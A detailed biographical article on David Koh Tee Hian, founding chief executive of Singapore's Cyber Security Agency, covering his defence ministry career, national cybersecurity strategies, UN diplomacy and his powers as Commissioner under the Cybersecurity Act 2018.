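# David Koh Tee Hian: from Singapore's defence ministry to the Cyber Security Agency

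## Education and career in the armed forces and the defence ministry

David Koh Tee Hian is a retired Singaporean public servant who was the founding chief executive of the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) from 1 April 2015 to 1 July 2026. He was also Singapore's first Commissioner of Cybersecurity, the officer who administers and enforces the Cybersecurity Act 2018, from 2018 to 1 July 2026. Gwenda Fong succeeded him in both offices. Koh's earlier career was in defence, first in uniform and then as a civilian official, and he kept a senior post in the defence ministry for more than three years after he became the CSA's chief executive.

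The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) is the civilian ministry that directs the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF), which relies heavily on national servicemen. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) is the national cybersecurity body. It is part of the Prime Minister's Office, but the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) manages it (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2026). Its duties include protecting critical information infrastructure (CII), the computer systems needed to deliver essential services such as power, telecoms and banking continuously.

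### Education and posts in uniform

Koh took a bachelor's degree in electrical and electronics engineering at King's College London and a master's degree in public administration at Harvard. The biography on Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page, which dates from after his retirement, lists both without years. MDDI's *Retirement and Appointment of Chief Executive of Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026) gives his age as 61 and his public service as 42 years, which suggests that he started in about 1984, aged about 19. He had probably not finished his first degree by then, so the 42 years may include national service or time at university, but the ministry did not explain its count.

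Official biographies give no dates for his military posts and no rank. They name two: Chief Signals Officer and Director Military Security.

The Chief Signals Officer heads Signals, the army formation that develops and runs the communications commanders use to direct their troops. The formation was an obvious place for an electrical engineer. It dates from 1966, when it consisted of the 1st SAF Signal Corps and a Communications and Electronics Department, according to Singapore Army's *Signals*. Singapore Army's *Organisation Structure* page lists a colonel in the post today, under the slightly different title of Chief Signal Officer.

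The Director Military Security protects military information, personnel and premises from spying and other interference. At least one other officer moved from that job to the technology side of the ministry. Cap Vista, a defence technology investment company, says in its profile *Yew Chee Leung* that Brigadier-General Yew was Director Military Security and later held the same Deputy Secretary post that Koh had held.

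Koh was probably a brigadier-general, but this is not established. Temasek Defence Systems Institute's *Management* page lists a "BG(NS) David KOH" among the former members of the institute's board. BG stands for brigadier-general, and NS marks an officer who has left regular service. Nothing on the page connects the entry to Koh's biography, and the name is not rare in Singapore. However, the institute draws board members from MINDEF, and the present Deputy Secretary (Technology) has a seat, which makes it likelier that the entry refers to Koh.

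### Deputy Secretary

A Deputy Secretary in a Singapore ministry ranks below the permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, and takes charge of one area. Koh's first such post was Deputy Secretary (Technology), which covered acquisition, technology and logistics for MINDEF and the SAF, according to *Distinguished Guest*, an October 2018 profile of him. He was already in the post in January 2015, when Malay Mail (2015) reported that he would become chief executive of CSA that April while keeping it.

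Koh was a civilian by 1 July 2016, when he was promoted to grade DX19 under the Defence Executive Officer scheme (MINDEF, *Over 500 SAF Personnel Promoted*, 2016). The scheme is the career structure for non-uniformed staff of MINDEF and the SAF (MINDEF, 2022), and its DX grades are the civilian counterpart to military ranks. MINDEF's promotion announcements include no table of equivalents, but they give a sense of how senior Koh was. *Recognising Over 500 Personnel from the SAF*, which covers a later round of promotions, groups staff reaching the lower grade of DX16 with new colonels and generals. In 2016 the ministry named Koh directly after the Chief of Defence Force, who heads the SAF, and ahead of the chiefs of the air force and army.

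His other title, Deputy Secretary (Special Projects), is less descriptive. Mobilium Global, a company whose chief executive met Koh at a conference when CSA was new, listed him as holding the Technology and Special Projects posts together, but its page is undated and the firm has no special knowledge of the ministry. *Distinguished Guest* is a more reliable source. By October 2018 he had given up the Technology post and was Deputy Secretary (Special Projects) and Defence Cyber Chief. Whatever "special projects" had meant earlier, it now meant cyber defence, as the profile describes the two roles together as leading and coordinating cyber defence policy, capability development and operations across the defence sector.

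### The I-net breach

In February 2017, MINDEF lost personal data to an intruder for the first time, and Koh explained the breach to the public.

The intruder targeted I-net, a network that gave national servicemen and staff internet access from dedicated terminals in SAF camps and MINDEF premises. Reservists on training used it to keep up with their civilian work and personal affairs. I-net held no classified material, but it stored users' identity card numbers, telephone numbers and dates of birth for their accounts. MINDEF detected the breach on 1 February and took the affected server offline. The intruder had got in weeks earlier and stolen the details of 854 people, according to MINDEF's *Oral Reply by 2nd Minister for Defence Mr Ong Ye Kung* (2017), the text of a statement to Parliament that April. Most news reports give the rounded figure of 850, which the ministry released first.

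Koh apologised at a briefing on 28 February, as Tham (2017) reported in *The Straits Times*, and MINDEF (2017) also apologised that day. The ministry said it had waited four weeks to tell the public because it needed to investigate first. Koh said that the attack "appeared to be targeted and carefully planned" (Malay Mail, 2017). MINDEF ruled out casual hackers and criminal gangs, and thought the real aim might have been to obtain official secrets. According to University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Data Breach of Singapore's Ministry of Defence*, Koh stressed that classified data and internal email were on a separate system with no connection to the internet.

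MINDEF has never publicly named a culprit. Security experts told Tham that a foreign government might be responsible, but Aloysius Cheang of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, was describing what states commonly do, not evidence from I-net. Ong told Parliament only that the method was consistent with a covert attack and that the findings would stay confidential for security reasons.

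The physical separation of networks worked as MINDEF had intended. Detection was less impressive, since an attacker had been inside for weeks, although Ong compared this with an industry average of about 150 days to discover a breach. He also promised a review of how the ministry stored personal data on its internet systems, where the loss had occurred.

MINDEF had alerted CSA and the Government Technology Agency so that they could check other government systems for similar break-ins. Koh, who headed CSA, was therefore in the unusual position of also answering for the ministry that had lost the data. GovInsider's *Singapore Ministry of Defence hacked with personal data stolen* introduced him as the CSA chief and then quoted him as MINDEF's Deputy Secretary. CSA found no breaches in other government networks.

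### The Defence Cyber Organisation

On 3 March 2017, three days after the briefing, Defence Minister Ng Eng Hen told Parliament that MINDEF would set up a Defence Cyber Organisation to lead cybersecurity across the defence sector. The ministry had been building towards this since at least 2013, when it started a Cyber Defence Operations Hub. It had a cyber test centre fully running by 2015, and in April 2016 Ng announced that the SAF would double its cyber defence personnel. Monch's *Defence Cyber Organisation to be Stood Up This Year*, a trade press report, described the breach as part of the inspiration for the new organisation. MINDEF is unlikely to have designed a body with four formations and a new vocation for conscripts in the thirty days between finding the intruder and Ng's speech, so the breach more probably made an existing plan urgent.

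The new body was to fill a gap between organisations. An attacker could target the SAF's military networks, the office systems of MINDEF and the SAF, the Defence Science and Technology Agency, DSO's research laboratories, related organisations or private defence contractors. MINDEF wanted one organisation to coordinate security for all of them and, when necessary, to help CSA with threats to the rest of the country.

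It had four formations. The Cyber Security Division, the operational arm, monitored the agencies in the cluster daily and responded to attacks on them. The Policy and Plans Directorate drew up the overall plan for building cyber defences. The Cyber Security Inspectorate carried out vulnerability assessments and checked that each part of the sector followed the policies. The Cyber Defence Group guarded the SAF's military networks around the clock. It had one unit for monitoring and another for incident response and audit, and it took in the existing test centre, where staff could evaluate tools and run exercises.

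Adrian Lim reported in *The Straits Times* that a Deputy Secretary would lead the organisation and a colonel, general or admiral would head each formation. By February 2019, for example, the director of cyber policy and plans was a brigadier-general, Mark Tan, whom MINDEF pictured at the opening of a new Cyber Defence School. According to MINDEF's *Cyber Defence*, the Cyber Defence Group came under the SAF C4 Command (command, control, communications and computers), which the SAF had formed in 2017 from its communications and information systems department. The group was also part of the Defence Cyber Organisation, so it answered to both a military commander and the organisation's civilian head.

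Koh became that civilian head, with the title Defence Cyber Chief. Monch reported his selection in 2017. He was 52 at the time, was still Deputy Secretary (Technology), and had been running CSA for two years.

Reports differ on the size of the force he was taking over. Shephard Media, another trade publisher, said it had around 2,600 soldiers and compared it to a regiment. Lim and Monch both treated 2,600 as a ten-year goal, and Lim quoted Ng on how large an increase this would be. The figure is better read as a goal, because MINDEF had yet to recruit many of these people. It planned to draw some of them from national servicemen with computing skills, whom it would post to a new cyber defence vocation from August 2017. These servicemen would monitor networks, contain incidents and examine the traces attackers left behind.

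Some of them might also work with CSA, and the SAF could send its cyber defenders to help protect the power grid, transport and telecommunications. Koh headed both CSA and the organisation that would lend it military specialists. This presumably made cooperation quicker, but it also left one official to weigh military and civilian needs for a small pool of experts.

In an early project under Koh, MINDEF ran a bug bounty programme from 15 January to 4 February 2018. In such a programme, an organisation invites friendly ("white hat") hackers to attack its systems and pays them for the flaws they report. Shephard Media's *Singapore strengthens its cyber defences* reports that MINDEF invited 100 local hackers and 164 from HackerOne, a company that arranges these programmes. Koh told Shephard Media that MINDEF was "an attractive, almost iconic target" for hackers. The programme was a considerable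 change for the ministry, which had kept its findings on the I-net breach secret less than a year before.

On 16 November 2018 Koh inaugurated the Defence Cyber Security Centre, which MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2019) calls the nerve centre for the defence sector. The centre combined threat intelligence, monitoring and investigation, and control of incident response. It covered the SAF's military networks, the systems that support MINDEF and SAF operations, and those of the Defence Science and Technology Agency and DSO. When analysts saw something odd in one network, they could warn the others before the same attacker tried them, and they could move technical staff to wherever an incident was worst. Response teams with members from all four organisations worked on site. They first decided which incidents were most urgent, then traced the cause, analysed any malicious software and helped to restore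 services. CSA could also call on these teams.

### Leaving the ministry

The inauguration is the last dated event at which Koh certainly held his MINDEF posts. Official biographies do not give the day he left them, but two undated profiles help narrow the range. RSA Conference's *David Koh* describes both Deputy Secretary posts as past and his service on a United Nations expert group for 2019–2021 as upcoming, so its text probably dates from 2019 or shortly before. Just Security's *David Koh* describes him as "most recently" Deputy Secretary (Special Projects) and Defence Cyber Chief, which suggests that he gave up the two posts together. He most likely left between late November 2018 and the end of 2019. MINDEF's fact sheet of 1 March 2019 does not show whether he still held the posts on that date, because it gives both titles, without "then" or "former", in a sentence about the previous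 November.

Koh remained on the boards of the Defence Science and Technology Agency and DSO after giving up his ministry posts, according to his Just Security profile. MINDEF and the SAF later placed more of their cyber defence under uniformed commanders. In December 2020 they formed a Cybersecurity Task Force under an officer who reports directly to the Chief of Defence Force, according to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* on the change. In March 2025 the SAF's digital and intelligence service inaugurated a Defence Cyber Command.

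## Founding and leading the Cyber Security Agency

When Koh became chief executive of CSA in April 2015, Singapore had been planning for cybersecurity for ten years, but two parts of government shared the work. The Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), which regulated telecoms and promoted the technology industry, launched the first national master plan in 2005. That plan concentrated on public-sector systems, and its successors extended to CII in 2008 and to businesses and individuals in 2013. IDA also ran the Singapore Computer Emergency Response Team (SingCERT). The Ministry of Home Affairs set up the Singapore Infocomm Technology Security Authority (SITSA) in 2009 to protect the country from cyber-attacks and espionage. According to CSA's 2016 strategy, SITSA also oversaw the security of CII, so both organisations were involved in protecting it.

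A series of incidents in 2013 and 2014 exposed weaknesses in Singapore's cyber security. In November 2013 hackers defaced web pages of the Prime Minister's Office and the Istana, the president's official residence, and others tried to bring down government sites. In June 2014 intruders got into about 1,560 accounts on SingPass, the login system for government services. That September hackers leaked the details of more than 300,000 customers of K Box, a karaoke chain. In *CSA’s 10th Anniversary Dinner*, a speech he gave as coordinating minister for national security, Shanmugam (2025) recalled defacements by the activist group Anonymous and a more serious case from 2014, in which an attacker with probable links to a foreign government entered the foreign ministry's systems and tried to steal sensitive information.

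### The announcement of January 2015

The Prime Minister's Office announced the new agency on 27 January 2015 (Tan, 2015, *Singapore sets up new cyber security agency*). Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean based the case for it more on essential services than on websites and customer records. He told reporters that power, transport and banking each had their own security concerns but depended on one another, so somebody had to watch the connections between them as well as each sector.

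CSA was to oversee the ten sectors that SITSA had already been monitoring: government, infocomms, energy, land transport, maritime, civil aviation, water, security and emergency services, health, and banking and finance. The new agency absorbed SITSA and SingCERT and took over the national master plan from IDA. Reports differ on whether the Cyber-Watch Centre, which monitored critical public-sector systems, also came under CSA. Malay Mail listed it among the bodies that would, while Tham (2015), in *New agency to direct Singapore's cyber defence*, described it as an IDA operation that CSA would work with. CSA's later list of what it absorbed omits the centre, which favours Tham's version.

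The government planned for CSA to start with 60 staff, 40 of them from SITSA and IDA. Shanmugam later said that the founding group had about 70 people and that CSA had almost 500 officers by July 2025.

CSA was part of the Prime Minister's Office, which funded it, but the communications ministry, now MDDI, managed it. Shanmugam explained that its place in the Prime Minister's Office gave CSA a clear mandate to drive policy and coordinate other agencies, in peacetime and in a crisis, while the ministry already dealt with the digital industry. Yaacob Ibrahim, the communications minister, became minister-in-charge of cyber security. Gerald Wang, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told reporters that the design was unusual in the Asia-Pacific, where agencies mostly countered threats separately. He also said that the government bought much of its IT in bulk, so an attacker who could break into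 one agency's systems could break into many, a weakness that a coordinating body would not fix by itself.

Koh, then 50, became chief executive-designate on 1 January 2015 and chief executive on 1 April, while keeping his post at MINDEF. The January date comes from lazy2hack's *Singapore to set up Cyber Security Agency* (2015), a blog post that follows the official announcement closely. If that date is right, Koh had been preparing for the job for almost four weeks before the public heard of it.

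When Koh retired, his ministry's permanent secretary said that he had built CSA "from the ground up". But in *Speech by Mr David Koh, Chief Executive of CSA* (2025), given at the agency's tenth-anniversary dinner, Koh said that CSA had not started from scratch. He gave much of the credit to SITSA's 30 officers and their leader, Ng Hoo Ming, who became his deputy for operations, and he named Teo as the politician who had championed the agency. He compared the early work to assembling a puzzle with no picture on the box, because the parts existed but no other country offered a blueprint that Singapore could copy.

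### Questions in Parliament

Low Thia Khiang, who led the opposition Workers' Party, raised the plan in Parliament on 9 March 2015, three weeks before CSA opened. Low (2015), in *COS 2015 Debate*, supported a central agency, arguing that a serious attack would damage Singapore's reputation as a financial and transport hub. He asked how the transition was going, how the government would train specialists, and what a S$130 million research programme launched in 2013 would contribute. He also asked how CSA would fit in with the National Security Coordination Secretariat, which coordinates security policy across government, so that threats were not missed between the two.

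Yaacob replied the next day that CSA would coordinate public and private efforts to protect national systems and would work closely with the secretariat, Tham (2015) reported in *Govt stake in telco network 'for security'*. CSA would also work on research with the National Research Foundation, which had so far given seven projects a total of S$42 million. Yaacob answered the question about research with figures, but his reply about the secretariat was less specific. Low had asked how the two bodies would interact, and Yaacob promised close work without describing a procedure.

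### Koh's approach to the job

Koh explained his thinking in an undated GovInsider interview, *Inside Singapore's Cyber Security Agency*. The interview probably dates from mid-2016 or later, because it mentions the government's decision to cut its email network off from the internet, which became widely known that year.

Koh thought a military career was good preparation because officers learn to make decisions with incomplete information while a situation is still developing. He said cybersecurity was similar because the threats changed quickly and defenders never saw all of them.

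By the time of the interview, the government counted 11 critical sectors, and Koh put energy, telecommunications and finance at the top. Traffic lights, factories and businesses stop without electricity, and he considered telecoms just as basic. He included finance because a serious disruption to Singapore's banks could do harm well beyond the country. He ranked the sectors by the damage a successful attack would cause rather than by how often attackers tried. Most attacks were on sectors that dealt directly with customers, which were easier to break into than the well-separated systems of the top three.

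Koh wanted to weigh security against usability and cost. "The only secure computer is the one that's still in the box," he said. CSA worked with each sector's regulator to find a balance that both could accept. Besides the expense, Koh was concerned that staff who found a security measure too inconvenient might work around it and leave the system more exposed than before. Designers had built many older government systems for convenience, when the risks were lower, and adding protection afterwards was expensive and annoyed users.

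The separation of government email from the internet is a hard case for this argument. In *Speech by Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong*, Lee (2016) said that officials could still browse the web, but only on a separate device, and that half of public agencies had begun the change by October 2016. This sacrificed a lot of convenience. The balance Koh described was apparently stricter for the government's own networks than for private companies.

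### The national strategies of 2016 and 2021

Yaacob Ibrahim gave a first outline of a national strategy six months after CSA opened, in *Opening Speech by Dr Yaacob Ibrahim* (2015). He set out three aims: adequate budgets, stronger capabilities in government and industry, and a larger local cybersecurity industry. He noted that Israel required 8% of government IT spending to go to security and South Korea 10%, and said that Singapore would do something similar. Singapore settled on 8%, according to Conventus Law (2016).

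CSA spent about a year consulting 50 government agencies, companies, associations and academic institutions, and Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong launched the finished strategy on 10 October 2016. CSA's *PM Lee Launches Singapore’s Cybersecurity Strategy* (2016) lists its four pillars:

- **Resilient infrastructure.** Operators of essential services would adopt systematic risk management and prepare plans for response and recovery. The government also promised a Cybersecurity Act for 2017, which Parliament passed in 2018.
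- **A safer cyberspace.** The government would act against cybercrime, and businesses and individuals would take more responsibility for their own protection.
- **A cybersecurity ecosystem.** Scholarships, retraining, research and support for start-ups would supply both skills and jobs.
- **International partnerships.** Singapore would work with other countries, above all in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), on cybercrime, training and rules for state behaviour.

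*Smart Nation, But will We Be Secure?*, a 2016 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, welcomed the clarity of the plan but warned that Singaporeans had come to expect protection from disruptive events. Koh shared this worry, telling GovInsider that people used to safe streets wrongly assumed they were equally safe online.

He later said in *Speech by Mr David Koh, Chief Executive, Cyber Security Agency Of Singapore* (2021), at a Malaysian conference, that such a strategy had to draw on several disciplines and that its makers needed the means to carry it out. His examples were the Cybersecurity Act, a plan for the systems that control industrial equipment, and another for the digital infrastructure that the general public uses. These are good evidence that CSA followed up its strategy, but weaker evidence of results. The Workers' Party's *Ministry of Communications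 and Information Committee of Supply 2020* (2020) records that Sylvia Lim, of the party, asked the government in March 2020 for its assessment of how the four pillars were progressing.

Teo launched a revised strategy on 5 October 2021. CSA's *Singapore Updates National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2021) explains that the strategy was updated because edge and quantum computing brought new risks, far more devices were online, cyber-attacks could increasingly cause physical disruption, and tensions between states had grown.

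*The Singapore Cybersecurity Strategy 2021* (2021) kept infrastructure, a safer cyberspace and international cooperation as its three pillars. The cybersecurity industry, previously a pillar, became one of two "foundational enablers", and the other was training people. The more important change was in scope. The infrastructure pillar had centred on CII in 2016, but CSA now also wanted resilience beyond CII and planned to secure the ordinary devices and applications on which the digital economy runs. It also proposed to make security simpler for users, whereas the earlier plan had mostly urged them to be careful. Abroad, it put more weight on technical standards and on getting states to follow the norms they had already agreed to.

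MDDI credits Koh with leading the work on both strategies. The ministry also says that Gwenda Fong, his eventual successor, was closely involved in the 2021 revision as an assistant chief executive of CSA.

### Training and research

Singapore was short of specialists throughout Koh's tenure. He told GovInsider that the country would need 9,700 skilled people. The worldwide shortfall was then forecast to reach 1.5 million by 2020.

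CSA's first large response was the Cyber Security Associates and Technologists Programme, which Yaacob announced in October 2015 and CSA ran with IDA. Companies trained recent graduates and mid-career IT staff on the job for specialised security roles. Singtel and ST Electronics were the first to take part, and two smaller Singaporean firms had joined by the following October. CSA also agreed with an association of security professionals and CREST, a British certification body, to bring CREST's qualifications for penetration testers to Singapore. Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weak points, and a common qualification would let employers judge the testers' competence.

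Koh inherited the research programme that Low had asked about. It began about 18 months before CSA, which later managed it jointly with the National Research Foundation. MDDI credits Koh with two later bodies, the CyberSG R&D Programme Office and the CyberSG Talent, Innovation and Growth Collaboration Centre.

None of this ended the shortage. Low returned to manpower planning in the 2019 budget debate, and another MP asked in October 2020 how many Singaporeans had trained in cybersecurity. In February 2026, four months before Koh retired, Kenneth Goh asked how the government would sustain a supply of talent. MDDI (2026) began its answer by saying that CII owners were accountable for acquiring the capabilities they needed. The repeated questions suggest that supply never caught up with demand, but demand was rising throughout, so they do not show that the programmes failed.

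### Singapore International Cyber Week

MDDI also credits Koh with starting Singapore International Cyber Week, the annual conference at which Lee launched the first strategy. It grew out of GovernmentWare, which began in 1991 to teach 50 public officers about IT security and had 3,000 participants by 2016. CSA added meetings for ministers, senior officials and prosecutors. The first Cyber Week drew more than 5,000 people from close to 50 countries, according to CSA's *Key Partnerships Established at the Inaugural Singapore International Cyber Week 2016* (2016). The tenth, in October 2025, drew over 13,000.

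The conference gave Singapore a regular venue for working with other countries in the region. ASEAN ministers held their first cybersecurity conference there in 2016, and Yaacob used it to announce a S$10 million programme to train officials from ASEAN countries.

Koh valued the event most as neutral ground. In 2025 he told journalists that few other events brought Chinese, Russian, American and EU representatives together (Solano, 2025, *In divided times, cybersecurity becomes the common language*). The guest list supports him at least in part, since the speakers in 2016 included the US State Department's coordinator for cyber issues and a director-general of China's internet regulator. He argued that states that avoided difficult conversations would face worse consequences later. It is harder to say what those conversations have achieved, because many are private and delegations do not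 come to sign agreements.

Koh also told the journalists that the conference was "number one or number two in the world". The Techsauce article *Singapore's Cyber Strategy* presents this as fact, but it is an interview with Koh and cites no other source for the ranking.

### The United Nations

Koh's most important diplomatic post was on a United Nations Group of Governmental Experts, where he represented Singapore from 2019 to 2021. The General Assembly had asked for a group to study threats in cyberspace, how international law applies there, and what rules and cooperation might reduce the danger. Experts from 25 states met in New York in December 2019 and in Geneva in February 2020. The pandemic delayed their work, and they held their last two sessions online in April and May 2021, according to the chair's letter in the group's report (United Nations, 2021).

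Most of the other members were diplomats or foreign ministry officials. Koh was one of the few who ran a technical agency, and it was his first time in such a group. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 28 May 2021, so China, Russia and the United States all had to accept the wording.

In *Remarks by Mr David Koh, Chief Executive, Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2021), delivered that day, Koh said he was pleased that the report explained in more detail the 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour that states had already agreed. He called its explicit reference to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, a remarkable achievement. He also welcomed its framework for helping developing countries build their defences. He had wanted to keep passages on supply chain security and on attribution, which means identifying who is responsible for an attack,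 but the negotiators cut them. He accepted the cuts as necessary for agreement.

A different UN body, the Open-Ended Working Group, was open to all member states. Singapore chaired the group that ran from 2021 to 2025 through the diplomat Burhan Gafoor, not Koh. Members elected Gafoor on 1 June 2021, and the group's reports to the United Nations show that he still chaired its final sessions. Koh's deputy, Gaurav Keerthi, also spoke for CSA, delivering Singapore's statement to an earlier working group in February 2021.

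MDDI says Koh designed the international strategy that led to the chairmanship. He may well have helped build Singapore's good reputation in the field, but Gafoor was the chair, and the ministry was writing a tribute to a retiring official.

### The cyber stability speech

On 9 April 2026, less than three months before he retired, Koh spoke at the technology conference GITEX Asia about how states could keep cyberspace stable while relations between them worsened. *Cyber Stability* (2026) is among the fullest statements of his views on international affairs.

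Koh said that the order that followed the Second World War had broken down and that nobody yet knew what would replace it. The idea of cyber stability came from Cold War thinking about how to prevent a crisis from turning into a war. Koh used the term to mean a cyberspace that people could use with reasonable confidence, and in which states still had disputes but managed them without escalating them.

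He feared that this was slipping away. Suspected attacks on Singapore by advanced persistent threats, the skilled and well-funded groups that often work for states, had increased fourfold between 2021 and 2024. Officials in various countries were now talking openly about "hack back", or attacking the attacker, which they had once discussed only in private. Koh was particularly concerned about miscalculation. It is often hard to tell who is behind an intrusion or what it is for, so a government could misread one and retaliate, and the other side could then respond.

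He proposed familiar remedies. States should show restraint and keep talking, including to those they disagreed with. Their cyber agencies should share information on threats and work together to disrupt common adversaries. Governments should also uphold their existing agreement that international law applies in cyberspace and that the 11 norms should guide their behaviour.

This is a natural position for a small state, which cannot protect itself by threatening others. Early in the speech Koh said that all countries would suffer without rules, "perhaps with the exception of the Great Powers". Those are the countries whose restraint matters most, but he gave them little new reason for it. He acknowledged that many people doubted whether international law and norms still mattered. He answered that states had to keep trying because everyone would lose without law and norms, and this time he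 made no exception for the great powers.

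## Commissioner under the Cybersecurity Act

Until 2018 CSA had a wide remit but few legal powers. The government had created it without an act of Parliament, so Koh could advise other organisations and coordinate their work, but he could not make a private company hand over its network plans or submit to an audit. The Cybersecurity Act 2018 gave him such powers as Commissioner of Cybersecurity.

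### Why CSA needed a law

The government set out its reasons in the Ministry of Communications and Information and CSA's *Public Consultation Paper on the Draft Cybersecurity Bill* (2017). Some regulators, such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore, could already enforce cybersecurity requirements on the companies they licensed, but others could not. PUB, the water agency, for example, had contracts with water suppliers but no power to impose extra conditions on them. The ministry considered amending the law for each sector, but thought this would be slow and produce inconsistent rules. It would also leave CSA unable to act on a threat outside the critical sectors, even one that affected a large part of the public.

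Some powers already existed in section 15A of the Computer Misuse and Cybersecurity Act, an older law mainly about hacking. The ministry carried these over as emergency powers for the minister and added what it called "sitting powers", which CSA's officers could use in ordinary incidents. It also wanted owners of CII to protect their systems before an incident, which the older law did not require.

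The paper said that CSA's chief executive would be Commissioner, but the Act does not require this. Section 4 lets the minister in charge of cybersecurity appoint any public officer, or an employee of a statutory body that the minister oversees. The government combined the two jobs as a matter of policy and kept them together when Gwenda Fong succeeded Koh.

### The timetable and Koh's appointment

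Work on the bill began in late 2015. The government published a draft on 10 July 2017, took comments until 24 August and introduced a revised bill on 8 January 2018. Parliament passed it on 5 February and the president assented on 2 March, according to the Government Gazette's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018). Most of the Act came into force on 31 August 2018, and the part on licensing cybersecurity companies followed on 11 April 2022.

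The exact date of Koh's appointment is uncertain. CSA's *Singapore's Cybersecurity Chief Receives Prestigious International Leadership Award*, a press release of 21 March 2018, describes him as "recently appointed Commissioner of Cybersecurity", but the section that creates the office took effect only five months later. MDDI gives only the year. A notice in the Gazette would establish the date, but none has been found, and section 4 does not require the minister to publish one.

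The government most likely chose Koh as Commissioner in March, soon after the president assented to the Act, so that he could prepare. He gained his powers on 31 August. By October, *Distinguished Guest* listed Commissioner first among his four posts and said he had legal authority to investigate incidents.

### What the Commissioner can do

Section 5 of the Act lists the Commissioner's duties, many of which Koh was already carrying out at CSA: advising the government, monitoring threats, representing Singapore abroad, developing the industry and raising public awareness. The larger change was the power to regulate critical information infrastructure (CII).

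Under section 7, the Commissioner can designate a computer system as CII if it is necessary for the continuous delivery of an essential service and its loss would have a debilitating effect on that service in Singapore. The Act's First Schedule lists 46 such services in 11 sectors, from electricity transmission to newspaper publishing. A designation lasts five years unless the Commissioner withdraws it, and since 2025 the Commissioner has been able to extend it.

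Only Koh could designate a system or withdraw a designation, though his deputy could use nearly all of his other powers. Designation notices need not appear in the Gazette, so the public cannot tell which systems he designated.

Designation places duties on the owner. The main ones are below, with the powers to investigate and the maximum penalties for failing to comply. Section numbers follow Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018), which includes the amendments in force since October 2025.

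| Power | Section | Who holds it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information about a CII system | 10 | Commissioner | S$100,000, two years in prison, or both |
| Give written directions to CII owners | 12 | Commissioner | S$100,000, two years in prison, or both |
| Receive reports of incidents | 14 | Commissioner | S$100,000, two years in prison, or both |
| Oversee audits and risk assessments | 15 | Commissioner | S$100,000, two years in prison, or both |
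| Make owners take part in exercises | 16 | Commissioner | S$100,000 |
| Investigate any threat or incident | 19 | Commissioner | S$5,000, six months in prison, or both |
| Investigate a serious threat or incident | 20 | Commissioner | S$25,000, two years in prison, or both |
| Order emergency measures | 23 | Minister | S$50,000, ten years in prison, or both |

Owners must assess their risks every year and, at least every two years, arrange an audit by an auditor whom the Commissioner has approved or appointed. The Commissioner also issues codes of practice under section 35A, formerly section 11. The codes have no legislative effect, but owners must comply with them. Breaking a code is not an offence in itself, but the Commissioner can direct an owner to follow it, and ignoring that direction is an offence.

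None of the penalties is for suffering an attack. The consultation paper treated incidents as inevitable and proposed penalties only for owners who did not cooperate. This approach gives companies less reason to hide a breach.

The investigation powers apply to any computer in Singapore, whether or not it is CII. The Commissioner can delegate them to assistant commissioners, most of whom were to come from the sector regulators, and to other officers.

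The strongest power belongs to the minister, who can sign a certificate under section 23 ordering any person or organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to an essential service or to national security. The order overrides contracts and most duties of confidentiality, but not legal privilege.

The minister also hears appeals. An owner has 30 days to challenge a designation, a written direction or a provision in a code, and must usually comply in the meantime. The minister can set up a panel of experts but need not follow its advice, and the minister's decision is final. The Government Gazette's *Cybersecurity (Appeals) Regulations 2025* (2025) set out a procedure much like a lawsuit, in which the Commissioner files a defence and the owner can reply.

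An appeal to the minister is a limited check on the Commissioner, because the minister also appoints and can direct the Commissioner. The decisions open to appeal do not include steps taken in an investigation under section 19 or 20.

### An example: a breach at a power company

Suppose the Commissioner has designated an electricity transmission company's control system as CII. An engineer finds unfamiliar software on a server connected to that system, and the security team suspects an advanced persistent threat.

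1. **Report.** The company must tell CSA within two hours of becoming aware of the incident. It then has 72 hours to supply further details and 30 days to submit a final report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity (Critical Information Infrastructure) (Amendment) Regulations entered into force*.

2. **First inquiries.** Under section 19, the Commissioner or an authorised officer can question the engineer and demand the server's logs. The company cannot refuse on the ground that a contract with its software supplier keeps the logs confidential, although it can still withhold legally privileged material.

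3. **Serious incident.** The logs show that the intruder could reach the controls for part of the grid. This creates a risk of disruption to an essential service, so section 20 applies. Officers can now order the company to disconnect the infected machines, remove the malicious software and install updates. They can scan its systems, copy files and, after reasonable notice, enter the building.

4. **Taking the server.** The officers want to examine the server in a laboratory, but the company objects because it needs the machine. They can take it only with the Commissioner's written authorisation. The Commissioner must first consult the company, and must be satisfied that the investigation needs the server, that no less disruptive method would work and that the benefit outweighs the harm to the business. The officers must return the server as soon as they have finished with it.

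5. **Order.** The investigation finds that the intruder came in through a remote maintenance connection. Under section 12, the Commissioner proposes a direction to close the connection by a certain date, considers the company's objections and then issues it. The company can appeal to the minister but must normally close the connection while it waits. If it simply ignores the direction, a court can fine it up to S$100,000, and up to S$5,000 more for each day that it continues to do so after conviction.

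If a blackout seemed imminent, the minister could step in under section 23. The minister could also give orders to other organisations, such as the supplier of the maintenance software.

### Objections to the bill

The government received 92 submissions on the draft. The ministry and CSA's consultation report, published in November 2017, describes respondents as generally supportive, but they had many complaints about the details, and the government changed the bill in response to several of them.

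Companies worried about answering to two regulators that might give conflicting orders. The government replied that assistant commissioners from each sector's regulator would oversee the companies they already knew, and that CSA would try to align its rules with existing ones. This was sensible, but it depended on the regulators having enough people who understood cybersecurity, and Singapore was short of them.

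Others said the Commissioner's powers were too broad and asked for safeguards and more specific thresholds. The government pointed to the conditions on seizing computers and said officers who misused information could face prosecution. It did not add numerical thresholds because it wanted to be able to act quickly. The consultation paper had described a serious incident as one that created a "real risk" of significant harm to CII or of disruption to an essential service, but the Act requires only "a risk".

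Respondents had more success with the practical rules:

- The draft made it an official secret that a system was CII. Companies said they would have to tell customers, suppliers and staff overseas, and the government dropped the idea.
- The draft required owners to give 90 days' notice before selling a system. Companies argued that sales were often confidential and hard to predict, so the Act asks for notice within seven days afterwards.
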